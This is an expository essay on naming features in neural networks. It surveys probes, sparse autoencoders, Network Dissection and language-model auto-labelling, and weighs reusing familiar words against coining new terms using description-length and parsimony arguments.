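# Naming Features Found in Neural Networks: When to Reuse an Existing Concept and When to Posit a New One

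## What is a feature, and what does a name for it claim?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Researchers look for properties that a network represents, called features, and try to describe them in words. For example, they may find that one part of a language model becomes active whenever a text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, and label it "Golden Gate Bridge". The label is a hypothesis about the feature, and it can be too broad, too narrow or wrong. An everyday word can also imply things about the feature that nobody has checked. Researchers therefore have to decide whether to use an existing word, qualify it, coin a new one, or leave the feature unnamed for now.

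### Activations, units and directions

A language model turns each token of a text (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers and passes that list through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list from the old one. The numbers at a given point are the model's activations, and each position in the list is a unit, or neuron. If a layer has 4,096 units, its activations at any moment are a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. A researcher can measure how far that point lies along any direction in the space, not only along the axes of single units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a well-known finding about word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent single words. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives roughly the list for "queen". On this reading, gender is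 a direction spread over many units.

Researchers find and test features with tools such as probes, steering and ablation. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a chosen property from the activations. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) gives the example of a probe for parts of speech, which should return determiner, noun, verb, preposition, noun for "The cat meows for dinner". Steering means adding a direction to the activations and watching how the output changes. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) mention a direction that pushes language models towards or away from refusing a request. Ablation means removing a unit or a direction to see what the model loses. An experimenter might remove part-of-speech information from BERT, an early Google language model, and check whether the model can still fill in missing words.

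A probe finds only the property that somebody trained it to find. A sparse autoencoder starts without one. It is a second network that learns to rewrite the activations x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + f₃(x)·d₃ + …

Each d is a direction, b is a constant, and each f gives the strength of its direction on the current input. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of the f's, so nearly all the f's are zero on any one token. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent and is a candidate feature. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token, and its reconstruction left up to 35 percent of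 the variance in the activations unexplained. Latent 31164353 responds to references to the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text.

Naming would be easier if every unit stood for one property. Some units in vision networks do, such as those that respond to curves and little else. Such units seem to be rare in large language models, where many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several things with no evident connection.

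The usual explanation is superposition. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore store far more features than it has units, with some interference when two features are present together. If each feature is rare, that seldom happens. Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a toy network with five features and only two dimensions. When the features were common, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent it stored all five as a pentagon, so each of the two units had to respond to several features.

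It is less certain that this happens in large models. Barez and colleagues call superposition a hypothesis and cite work in which polysemantic units arose even though the network had no more features than units. Either way, a name for a single unit may refer to a mixture of features, so most researchers now prefer to name directions.

### Three definitions of "feature"

The word "feature" itself has no settled definition, and the choice matters for naming. Elhage and colleagues considered three.

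Defining a feature as any function of the input seems too broad. "Cat" and "car" look like features, while "cat plus car" looks like a mixture of the two, but all three would count as features under this definition.

One could instead require that a feature be a property humans understand. This fits the examples that made people interested in the subject, but it rules out too much. The authors' counterexample is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. If it discovered a chemical structure that matters for protein folding, people might not understand the structure at first, but it would be odd to deny that the network had found a feature.

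"Toy Models of Superposition" offers a working definition of a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron. Curve detectors qualify because they appear repeatedly in capable vision models. Its authors acknowledge that this definition is slightly circular and say they are not overly attached to it.

Only the human-understandable definition requires a feature to match a human concept. Under that definition, an unnamed feature is one that fits a human concept but that nobody has named yet. Under the large-network definition, researchers need evidence to determine whether a human word fits each feature.

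Researchers still use the word in both senses, sometimes within one paper. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information and say that it need not have a natural human description. They introduce "feature" as a term for representations of human-interpretable concepts, but their formal definition omits that restriction and requires only that a feature predict and causally affect the presence of a concept. A concept found only in machines would therefore have features under the formal definition but not under the introductory one. The wider sense, in which a feature is any property that a network represents, seems preferable here because it leaves open whether existing words are adequate.

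### Four claims in one label

A unit described in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) shows how much one label can cover. It belongs to a network with 4,096 units, trained to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) in 82 million Amazon product reviews without being told which were favourable. The researchers found the unit by inspecting which ones a classifier of reviews relied on. A simple threshold on that unit sorted IMDB film reviews into positive and negative with 92.30 percent accuracy, compared with 92.88 percent for a classifier using all 4,096 units. When the researchers fixed the unit at +1 and had the network write reviews, it produced praise. At −1 it produced complaints, though some contained stray positive sentences. They suggest this may be because the training data held more than five times as many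 five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

They named it the sentiment unit. Someone who uses that name could mean any of the following:

- The unit fires on certain inputs. Its value is high after favourable reviews and low after unfavourable ones.
- The unit causes certain outputs. Changing its value changes the tone of what the network writes.
- The unit represents sentiment. It stands for the attitude that people mean by the word, and not for something that merely accompanies it in reviews, such as a star rating.
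- The network is in a mental state. It is pleased or displeased with the product.

Evidence for one of these claims is not automatically evidence for the next. Templeton and colleagues treat the first two separately, asking whether the relevant concept is reliably present when a latent is active, and whether changing the latent changes the model's behaviour in a relevant way. Researchers often go on to make the third claim without separate evidence for it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) criticises much research for implicitly claiming that a model has a concept after showing only that a probe predicts a label.

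The mental-state claim is easy to set aside for sentiment. With the unit at +1, the network wrote a review that begins "Best hammock ever!", and presumably no reader took this as evidence that it liked hammocks. The claim is harder to set aside with a label such as "lying", and Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes concepts, such as *cat*, from propositions, such as *the cat sat on the mat*. A probe for *cat* finds only a concept. A belief or a wish is normally an attitude towards a proposition, so someone who has found only the concept would still have to find both a proposition and an attitude towards it to show that the network has a belief.

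### When does a unit represent something?

Most labels seem to make the third claim, which needs a standard of evidence. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023) proposes three conditions under which a pattern of activations h represents a property Z, and a test for each.

The first condition is that the activations h must carry information about Z. The test is whether a probe can predict Z from activations it did not see in training. The information that h carries about Z is I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h), where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z before h is known and H(Z|h) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. A probe's expected loss is never smaller than H(Z|h), so I(Z;h) is at least H(Z) minus that loss.

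However, activations can carry information that the model doesn't use. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* reports that when researchers removed part-of-speech information from BERT in 2021, the model predicted words almost as well as before. The condition of use therefore requires that the system draw on the information to perform its task. To test this, an experimenter reduces the information about Z in the activations, leaves information about other properties intact, and checks whether performance drops in the expected way. Suppose a model has to continue "the man with the children" and gives "is" 99 percent and "are" 1 percent. If removing the information about singular and plural moves the split to 50–50, that is evidence of use. If the model gives "was" 99 percent instead, the experimenter has disturbed something else.

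Finally, the activations must be able to misrepresent Z. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) explains that a representation can be false, unlike the information that smoke carries about fire, which is always true. Harding imagines that BERT wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher attributes the error to the model representing "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher can test this by altering the activations until probes classify "waltzes" as a noun. If the model then rates the sentence as more acceptable, the diagnosis gains support.

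The information condition supports the claim that a unit fires on certain inputs, and the use condition supports a claim about what the unit causes. Only all three conditions together support the claim that it represents a given concept. None of them supports a claim about a mental state, since Harding's account covers representations by components of a system and not the states of the whole system. She offers the conditions as building blocks for a theory rather than as strictly necessary and sufficient.

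Not everyone accepts the last condition, misrepresentation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) has a nearly identical information requirement and a related use requirement, but drops misrepresentation because it holds that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain why a system succeeds or fails. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, keep the condition but change the test. They would insert information about Z into the activations for an input that lacks Z and see whether the model predictably makes the corresponding mistake. This is easier than Harding's correction of real errors, but it is close to ordinary steering and so adds less to the causal evidence.

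Whatever its place in a general theory, the misrepresentation condition is useful for naming, as the sentiment neuron shows. The IMDB result satisfies the information condition, at least for film reviews. Holding the unit at +1 or −1 provides some evidence that the model uses this information, although Radford and colleagues did not remove the information and check whether predictions got worse. Misrepresentation might be found in the 7.7 percent of reviews that the threshold gets wrong. But the researchers describe the unit as a running estimate of local sentiment, and they suspected that their model's representation of a long document mostly reflects its last few sentences. If so, a hostile review that ends with a kind remark could leave the unit positive, which is an error if the label is "sentiment of the review" but correct if it is "sentiment of the latest sentences". Researchers can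 count a unit's mistakes only after fixing what it is supposed to represent, because changing the label after each apparent mistake would make them all count as correct.

### Reuse, qualify, coin or leave unnamed

A researcher can reuse an existing term unchanged. "Golden Gate Bridge" is probably among the safest terms to reuse, because it refers to one object and people agree on which one.

A more cautious option is to qualify the term. For the 2017 unit, "local sentiment in product reviews" would be a narrower claim than "sentiment". The restriction to products has some basis, because Radford and colleagues noted that their model did not seem sensitive to concepts specific to other domains, such as hospitality and atmosphere in reviews of businesses. Qualifiers can also be wrong. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021), a survey, describes how researchers first identified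 a "horse racing" neuron, then generated new contexts for it and found that it responded to racing in general.

Researchers can also coin a term. "Induction head", a successful example, refers to a component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes whatever followed it. This is part of a mechanism rather than a feature, but the reason to coin a name for a feature would be the same, that no ordinary word has the intended meaning. One proposal would even give the sentiment neuron's concept a new word.

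The remaining choice is to leave the feature unnamed and use only its index number, such as 31164353 for the feature labeled "Golden Gate Bridge". For many latents this may be the honest choice. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) observes that many features are hard to interpret, and that even a label people can readily assign does not show that the feature matches a concept they use in their own reasoning. Some latents provide no activations to describe. About 65 percent of those in the largest dictionary of Templeton and colleagues never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. Even an index number carries an assumption. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, unseen entities that researchers posit to explain what they see. Numbering a latent already treats it as such an entity, even though retraining can change the dictionary.

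## How are names produced, and why do the methods favour existing words?

Most naming procedures either compare a unit or direction with a list of words and return the best fit, or ask a language model to write a short phrase. Few allow a feature to go unnamed, so they nearly always return a label. The label is usually an existing word, partly because of how the procedures work. Readers therefore need to know which other labels a procedure could have returned to judge how much its label reveals about a network.

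### Matching a unit to a list of concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the naming of units in image-recognition networks, and many later methods share their basic design. They merged several image collections into a dataset called Broden, which records where each of 1,197 concepts appears, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. The procedure then takes one unit at a time:

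1. Run every image through the network and record how active the unit is at each position.
2. Mark the 0.5 percent of positions where the unit is most active.
3. Compare the marked area with the area that shows each concept.
4. Return the concept with the greatest overlap, provided the overlap exceeds 0.04.

The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = (area that is marked and shows the concept) / (area that is marked or shows the concept, or both)

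It is 1 if the two areas coincide and 0 if they do not touch. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, give a miniature example with six positions and three concepts, where 1 means that the unit is active or the concept is present:

| | Positions 1 to 6 | IoU with the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | 1 1 1 0 0 0 | |
| Concept A | 1 1 0 0 1 1 | 2/5 |
| Concept B | 1 1 0 1 0 0 | 2/4 |
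| Concept C | 1 0 1 0 1 1 | 2/5 |

The unit and concept B share two positions and together cover four, so their IoU is 0.5. That is the highest score, so the unit gets the label B, even though B is missing from one position where the unit is active and present at one where the unit is inactive.

Scores in real networks are much lower. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, found that the best single concept for each of 512 units in a scene-recognition network had a mean IoU of 0.059. The 0.5 percent threshold partly explains the low scores, because a concept that covers 5 percent of all positions cannot have an IoU above 0.1, however well it fits the unit.

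Network Dissection can only return concepts that are in the Broden dataset. Bau and colleagues acknowledged that a unit could match a concept people understand and still score badly because Broden does not include it. Every entry also had to correspond to an English word and have at least ten example images, which excluded newly coined terms. The effect was largest in the network's first layer, where Broden had few suitable terms for colours and textures. For units in that layer that people could interpret, raters accepted 37 percent of the automatic labels and 82 percent of the human-written ones. In the last of the five layers tested, the figures were 71 and 91 percent.

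Mu and Andreas enlarged the set of possible labels by combining listed concepts with AND, OR and NOT. Network Dissection had labelled one unit "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-concept formula showed that the unit responded to sports fields in general, except football fields, and raised the IoU to 0.17. Across all units, formulas of up to ten concepts raised the mean IoU from 0.059 to 0.099. Some formulas, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", are qualified names in the sense of the previous section.

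Other formulas result from a missing concept. One unit received the label "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", but when Mu and Andreas looked at the images, they saw that it detected vertical rails, for which Broden has no annotation. Of 128 units they inspected by hand, 28 responded to a coherent visual pattern although the words in the formula had no obvious relation to each other. Another 40 responded to at least some things that really were unrelated. The formulas alone do not reliably distinguish these two cases, so somebody has to look at the images.

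The search may miss even the best available formula. There are too many combinations to try, so Mu and Andreas used beam search, which builds formulas one concept at a time and keeps only the most promising at each step. In the six-position example, the best formula that uses each concept at most once is "(C AND NOT A) OR B", with an IoU of 3/4. But "C AND NOT A" scores only 1/3, so a search that keeps the two best partial formulas discards it and returns "A AND B", which scores 2/3. La Rosa and Gilpin developed a search that always finds the best formula, and found that 10 to 40 percent of the labels from beam search were suboptimal when concepts overlapped.

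The obvious remedy for missing concepts is a longer list. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) let the user type in any concepts and have a segmentation model mark where each appears, without human annotation. The user can also inspect the results and revise the list, so someone who noticed the rails could add "vertical rails" and run the search again. This seems an improvement, but the user still has to think of the concept first. The segmentation model also assigns each pixel to the most likely concept on the list, so it may label areas that show an unlisted concept as a listed one.

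### Matching a direction to the nearest word

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, in *Discover-then-Name*, name latents without comparing them to annotated images at all. They use CLIP, a model that places images and their captions close together in a shared space. After training a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image activations, they take the dictionary vector d of each latent and compare it with CLIP's embeddings of the 20,000 most frequent English words. The latent receives the word v that maximises

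cos(d, T(v))

where T(v) is the embedding of the word and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The idea is that the dictionary vector is what the autoencoder would reconstruct if only that latent were active, so it should resemble a word that CLIP associates with such images.

The labels depend heavily on the vocabulary. Two latents were both named "bridge", though one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. When Rao and colleagues added those two phrases to the vocabulary, the latents got the more precise names. When they removed "bridge" instead, the same latents were labelled "prague", a city with a prominent arch bridge, and "lisbon", a city with a prominent suspension bridge. A reader who saw only the label "prague" would have no reason to suspect that the latent responds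 to bridges.

Naming a latent after the word with the highest cosine similarity always gives it an existing word, even if its similarity to every word in the list is low. Rao and colleagues asked people to judge latents with high, intermediate and low similarity to their assigned word. The low-similarity latents had also received ordinary English names, but the images that activated them were less consistent with each other, which suggests that some of these latents correspond to no concept people would recognise.

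Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe methods of this kind with one formula. Each method has a list of concepts C and a measure of similarity, and returns the concept on the list that is most similar to the unit on a sample of inputs. They prove that, with high probability, the similarity of the chosen concept is at most 2r below that of the best concept on the list. If the measure of similarity is accuracy (the share of inputs on which the unit and the concept agree), then

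r = √( ln(2|C|/δ) / 2n )

where |C| is the number of concepts, n is the number of inputs and δ is the permitted chance of failure. With 10,000 inputs and δ = 0.05, the margin 2r is about 0.046 for a list of 1,197 concepts and about 0.052 for a list of 20,000. Statistical reliability is therefore a weak reason for keeping a list short. But the theorem compares the chosen label only with other labels on the list, and "prague" could satisfy it perfectly well once "bridge" is gone.

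The lists also favour common categories before any matching begins. Rao and colleagues used the most frequent words in English. Mu and Andreas, working on a language network, used the 2,000 most common words in its dataset, along with parts of speech and measures of word overlap. This is reasonable, since rare words have few examples to match against, but it means the lists usually leave out rare or technical terms, even when one would fit best.

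### Asking a language model or a person

Open-vocabulary naming doesn't use a list. A researcher runs a large body of text through the network, collects the passages that activate a feature most strongly, and gives them to a language model, which writes a phrase describing what they have in common. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a survey by Feldhus and Kopf (2025), traces the approach to Bills and colleagues at OpenAI, who used GPT-4 in 2023 to label the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. Researchers have since applied it to the latents of sparse autoencoders.

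Researchers usually ask the language model for a short description that others will understand, although it could return any string, including a word it invented. They often score a label by whether a second model can use it to predict the feature's activations, and a coined word without a definition would do badly on this test.

Short descriptions also tend to be broad. Feldhus and Kopf illustrate the procedure with a schematic feature whose strongest examples mention childhood memories, an appreciation for the power of science, and the rewarding aspects of a career. The label is "Personal experiences or opinions". The much narrower "Sentences from application essays" would also fit all three examples, but the broader label is the safer guess. Feldhus and Kopf report, citing Bills and colleagues, that language models often write labels that are too generic, and that the label changes with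 the prompt and the choice of model. They also ask whether these models prefer simple categories, such as city names, to relational ones, such as subject-verb agreement, but leave that question for future research.

The choice of examples introduces a separate bias, which Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) measured for image networks in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*. They showed GPT-4.1 images that activate a latent and images that do not, asked for a label, and scored the label by how well it identified other activating images, with 50 percent equivalent to guessing. For microscope images of tissue, labels scored 63.6 percent when based on the most extreme examples and 69.9 percent when based on examples from anywhere above the 40th percentile of activation. For satellite images, the score rose from 65.0 to 71.2 percent when the examples came from the upper half of activations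 instead of the extreme.

The strongest examples may often be outliers. A latent for pale staining may respond most strongly to empty slides, which have almost no stain but are poor examples of pale tissue. A model that sees only those slides might label the latent "blank image". For computer-generated faces, where such outliers are rare, fairly strong examples gave better labels than a wider range, so no single range of examples is best in every case.

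Network Dissection has a similar limitation, since it ignores all but the top 0.5 percent of activations. La Rosa and Gilpin, working with user-supplied lists, instead divide a unit's activations into five ranges and label each separately. Their labels had a mean IoU of 0.212 in the weakest range and 0.079 in the strongest. These figures show that a label for the strongest activations may leave out most of what a unit responds to. They don't mean that the weak ranges are easier to understand, because weak activations probably cover more of each image, which makes a high overlap easier to achieve.

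Showing the model contrasting images also helps narrow a label. On the faces, Meissen and colleagues obtained 62.0 percent without non-activating images and 65.9 percent with randomly chosen ones. Artificial pairs of images that differed only in the relevant concept raised this to 67.2 percent, but such pairs made the labels worse for tissue and satellite images. It is easy to produce the same face without glasses, but it is unclear what the same picture without "open water" would be.

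A person who labels features by hand has the most freedom. Feldhus and Kopf describe a group of components in GPT-2 that together complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The researchers who worked out how these components interact introduced names such as "name mover heads" and "S-inhibition heads", which no list of everyday words would have contained. (A head is a component that moves information from one token to another.)

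People also have preferences when they label units. Bau and colleagues found that a second group of raters agreed with human labels more often in the last layer, where units tend to detect objects and parts, than in the first, where they tend to detect colours and textures. In one case the person wrote "horizontal lines" where the procedure returned "crosswalk", and in another the person wrote "windows" where it returned "chequered", so neither consistently chose the familiar object. The greater obstacle to labelling by hand is the amount of work, since nobody can inspect every latent of a large dictionary.

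### Starting from a word

In supervised methods, a researcher first chooses a word and then trains a probe for it. The probe's weights give a direction, which is named after the word. Radford and colleagues found the sentiment neuron in roughly this way.

Searching a network for known concepts misses any concept for which nobody has supplied examples, and it can also make human words seem to fit the network better than they do. Meissen and colleagues trained probes for known facial attributes, then asked GPT-4.1 to name the resulting directions without telling it the attributes. The generated labels scored 85.2 percent, close to the original labels' 88.2 percent. With contrasting images chosen in the same way, labels for the latents of a sparse autoencoder on the same faces scored only 65.9 percent. Some of the difference may come from poor latents rather than missing words. Still, success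 at naming directions that were found using known words is weak evidence that words exist for other directions.

Finding a direction that matches a given word is also a different task from naming a given direction. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as the set of inputs that fit a word and a latent as the set of inputs that activate it. Suppose a latent is active on every picture of a tiger and every picture of a car. A search that starts from "tiger" will find this latent because it is active on every tiger picture, but someone who starts from the latent will find that "tiger" describes only part of what activates it.

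Zhang and colleagues also show that some words have no single matching latent, even in an ideal autoencoder of the standard type. Each latent divides the space of activations with one flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if all the examples lie on one side and everything else lies on the other. This fails for a concept whose examples are surrounded by those of other concepts. A linear probe has the same restriction, but training one still produces a best-fitting direction, so the researcher has to notice that the fit is poor.

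### What would "no good match" require?

First, the procedure needs a cutoff below which it returns no name. Network Dissection used one in 2017, an IoU of 0.04, but chose that figure by convention and noted that other thresholds would change how many units received labels. Rao and colleagues discarded latents whose similarity to the assigned word was too low, but only in one evaluation, against a dataset with a limited set of attributes.

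A good cutoff depends on the measure. In one simulation by Yan and colleagues, a unit is active on 5 percent of inputs and a rare concept is present in 0.1 percent. The two agree on about 95 percent of inputs, but so would the unit and a concept that never occurred. A cutoff on this agreement, or accuracy, could therefore accept almost any rare concept. The pair's IoU is only 0.018.

One way to set the cutoff is to measure how well arbitrary directions score. Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the activations of one layer, which mixes the units together without losing information. The number of distinct concepts that passed the cutoff fell by 80 percent. This is good evidence that the original matches were not just a product of searching a long list. Some mixed directions still passed, however, so a stricter cutoff might be appropriate for anyone who wants to be confident in a single label.

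A cutoff alone would not show why a feature has no good match. The feature may respond to a jumble of unrelated things, or to something coherent that the list does not contain. Rao and colleagues separated these cases in their user study by asking first whether the images shared a recognisable concept, and then whether the assigned name was accurate. Some latents passed on the first question and failed on the second. These are candidates for a better name, though not necessarily a new word, since English already has phrases such as "vertical rails" and "arch bridge", which were missing from the lists.

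Recent methods come close to such an output but don't provide it. Yan and colleagues can return a set of possible concepts with a guaranteed probability of including the true one. This shows uncertainty, but the guarantee has no clear meaning if the true concept is not on the list of candidates. Meissen and colleagues score each label and could withhold labels that score below a cutoff, but they use the scores to compare ways of generating labels instead.

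Zhang and colleagues provide an exact test for the opposite question, whether a given word has a match in the dictionary. The test finds all the latents that are active on every example of the concept, and then all the inputs that activate every one of those latents. If these inputs are exactly the examples of the concept, the latents together represent it. If they include other inputs, no combination of latents that requires them all to be active can represent the concept exactly. The test is strict, since one mislabelled picture of a tiger could make "tiger" fail.

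## What does parsimony recommend?

Researchers often have to choose between a familiar word that fits a feature roughly and a new concept that fits it better. Parsimony, also known as Ockham's razor, is the principle that the simpler of two explanations is preferable if all else is equal. Which option it favours depends on how one measures simplicity and on how much data the label has to cover. The familiar word seems simpler because it adds nothing to the vocabulary, but if it fits badly, it leaves many exceptions to account for, and these may add more complexity than a new definition would.

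### Three measures of simplicity

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, distinguish three measures, and on each of them a lower value is better:

- Parsimony, in a narrow sense, is the number of entities that an explanation posits.
- Conciseness is description length, the number of bits it takes to state the explanation to someone who already has certain background knowledge.
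- Complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that generates the explanation.

These measures can rank the same two labels differently. Suppose a feature fires on passages such as "I WANT MY MONEY BACK!!!", and the labels "anger" and "capital letters followed by exclamation marks" predict its activity equally well. "Anger" is simpler by description length, because English speakers already know the word. But the typographical label is simpler by program complexity, because a one-line program can find capital letters and exclamation marks, whereas a program that recognises anger would need a great deal of information about language and people.

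It is unclear which label posits fewer entities. "Anger" is one concept, while "capital letters and exclamation marks" combines two. But nobody doubts that the text contains capital letters and exclamation marks, while "anger" may posit something further that the network represents. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that it is not always clear what counts as an entity, and that a simple count treats very complicated things and very simple ones alike. They consider the number of entities a weaker measure than the other two, but they also say that finding an appropriate measure of simplicity for interpretability is an open problem.

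Description length seems the most useful of the three for naming, since a label is a message to readers who already know many words. Program complexity, which no general procedure can compute, does not account for that knowledge. It is still a useful reminder that a short word can stand for a complicated concept.

### Bits for the name and bits for its errors

Imagine that two people have the same text, but only one of them knows on which tokens a feature fires. That person can inform the other by sending a label, followed by a list of the tokens where the label gives the wrong answer. The total cost is

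bits to state the label + bits to correct its errors

A false alarm is a token to which the label applies although the feature does not fire. A miss is a token on which the feature fires although the label does not apply. If the label applies to K of N tokens, with a false alarms and m misses, the corrections take about

log₂ C(K, a) + log₂ C(N − K, m)

bits, where C(K, a) is the number of ways to choose a tokens out of K. (This omits the few bits it takes to say how many errors there are.)

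In an invented example, a feature fires on 1,000 of 100,000 tokens. Labeling it "anger" takes 10 bits, enough to pick one word from a list of 1,024. The word also applies to 1,000 tokens, but the feature fires on only 700 of them, which leaves 300 false alarms and 300 misses. Correcting the false alarms takes about 876 bits and correcting the misses takes about 2,937, so the total, including the label, is about 3,800 bits. A new concept takes 200 bits to define but makes only 50 errors of each kind, which take about 900 bits to correct. Its total is about 1,100 bits, much less than the total for "anger".

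Now suppose that the researcher has seen only 1,000 tokens, with 10 firings. "Anger" makes three errors of each kind and the new concept makes one of each. The total is about 44 bits for "anger" and 213 bits for the new concept, so reusing "anger" gives the shorter description. The new concept is still more accurate, but it saves only 21 bits of corrections and takes 190 more bits to state. At the error rates of the larger sample, the two totals are equal at roughly 6,500 tokens, or 65 firings.

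Which label is simpler therefore depends on the amount of data. A researcher with only a few examples has good reason to start with a familiar word, and may have equally good reason to drop it after looking at more text.

The calculation also counts the whole definition against one feature, although people can reuse a concept once they have learned it. Suppose the new concept takes 10 bits to mention once defined, and fits ten features equally well, each observed on 1,000 tokens. Describing all ten then takes 200 bits for the definition and about 23 bits per feature, or 433 bits in all, compared with 442 using "anger". "Induction head" has probably saved enough bits through reuse to make up for its definition, since Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite evidence that models reuse induction heads for many tasks. English speakers also had to learn what "anger" means, but they have already done so.

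The same method works for qualified terms. Suppose that a narrower phrase, such as "anger at a company", takes 25 bits and removes 250 of the 300 false alarms, and that a wider phrase, such as "anger or contempt", also takes 25 bits and removes 250 of the 300 misses.

| Label | Bits to state it | Misses and false alarms in 100,000 tokens | Total bits | Misses and false alarms in 1,000 tokens | Total bits |
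|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Anger" | 10 | 300 and 300 | 3,800 | 3 and 3 | 44 |
| Narrower phrase | 25 | 300 and 50 | 3,200 | 3 and 1 | 55 |
| Wider phrase | 25 | 50 and 300 | 1,600 | 1 and 3 | 43 |
| New concept | 200 | 50 and 50 | 1,100 | 1 and 1 | 213 |

On the larger sample, the wider phrase saves much more than the narrower one because misses take more information to correct than false alarms. A false alarm has to be picked out from the 1,000 tokens the label covers, while a miss has to be picked out from the other 99,000. A qualifier that only narrows a term cannot recover any misses, so it is of limited use if a rare feature also fires outside the familiar category.

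The new concept needs the fewest bits in total on the larger sample because neither phrase is as accurate. If the 40-bit phrase "anger or contempt, in complaints" made just 50 errors of each kind, its total would be about 940 bits, fewer than the new concept needs. A new concept is usually defined in existing words, so it differs from a long qualified phrase partly in degree. A new word is most useful when the phrase is long and people need it often.

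Real figures would be harder to obtain because "anger" has no standard length in bits. A researcher would have to choose one, for example by using the word's frequency in English. The calculation also treats a feature as on or off, ignoring how strongly it fires. It is probably better for comparing labels roughly than as a precise rule.

### Stretching a label to cover exceptions

People can rescue almost any label by adding exceptions to it. The physicist David Deutsch argues that good explanations should be hard to vary, meaning that one cannot easily change their details without making them worse. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt his example of the seasons. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter is sad whenever her daughter visits Hades. This implies that winter comes everywhere at once, which is false, so the myth is at least testable. But one could replace the characters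 and their motives and keep the same prediction. The correct explanation, the tilt of Earth's axis, implies that the seasons are reversed in the southern hemisphere, and one cannot replace its parts in this way without changing what it predicts.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an explanation E as hard to vary if no small edit increases

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

where Acc(E) is the probability of the observed data if E is true, and k(E) is the complexity of E. Data with probability p take −log₂ p bits to encode. So if k is the number of bits needed to state the label and the logarithm has base 2, this quantity is the two-part cost with its sign reversed. An edit is then worthwhile only if it saves more bits of correction than it costs to state.

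Changing "anger" to "anger, except in sports reports" adds 15 bits to the label. In the sample of 100,000 tokens, the exception has to remove at least nine false alarms to save more bits than it adds. Otherwise, the plain label is better. Extending the label to "anger, and also recipes with chillies" would save bits after recovering only two misses, because each miss takes more bits to record than a false alarm. But the net saving would be less than one bit, and two cases are weak evidence that the feature would fire on other such recipes.

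A second test asks whether the addition makes sense given the rest of the explanation. Building on work by the philosopher Samuel Schindler, Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure how ad hoc an added hypothesis H is by

P(H) − P(H | E, B)

where B is background knowledge. The value is positive if the original explanation and the background knowledge make H less likely than it was before. "Anger, including sarcasm" would do well on this test, because people often express anger through sarcasm. The recipes would do badly, because a feature for anger is less likely than an arbitrary feature to respond to recipes.

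### Description length in sparse autoencoders

The choice of dictionary determines which candidate features need names in the first place. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply the two-part cost to this choice. In their scheme, a sender transmits the dictionary once and then, for each token, the strengths of the active latents. If L₀ latents are active, the dictionary has D entries and each strength takes s bits, then the description of one token takes at most about

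L₀ × (s + log₂ D)

bits. The term log₂ D is the cost of saying which latent is active. Standard training encourages sparsity, a low L₀, and so in effect counts entities. It ignores the fact that it takes more bits to pick a latent from a larger dictionary.

One paper compares a typical autoencoder for GPT-2, a language model with 768 activations at each layer, with two extremes. The autoencoder has 25,000 latents, of which 65 are active on a token, and needs 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 activations directly takes 5,376 bits. A dictionary with a separate entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens would need only one active latent. The paper gives 13,993 bits for this case, but it appears to have multiplied the 7 bits for the latent's value by the roughly 1,999 bits that identify the latent. Adding them, as the formula requires, gives about 2,006. The typical autoencoder has the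 shortest description either way, but it loses about 7 percent of the variance in the activations, while the extremes lose none. The one-latent figure also leaves out the bits needed to describe the dictionary, which would have about 10⁶⁰² entries.

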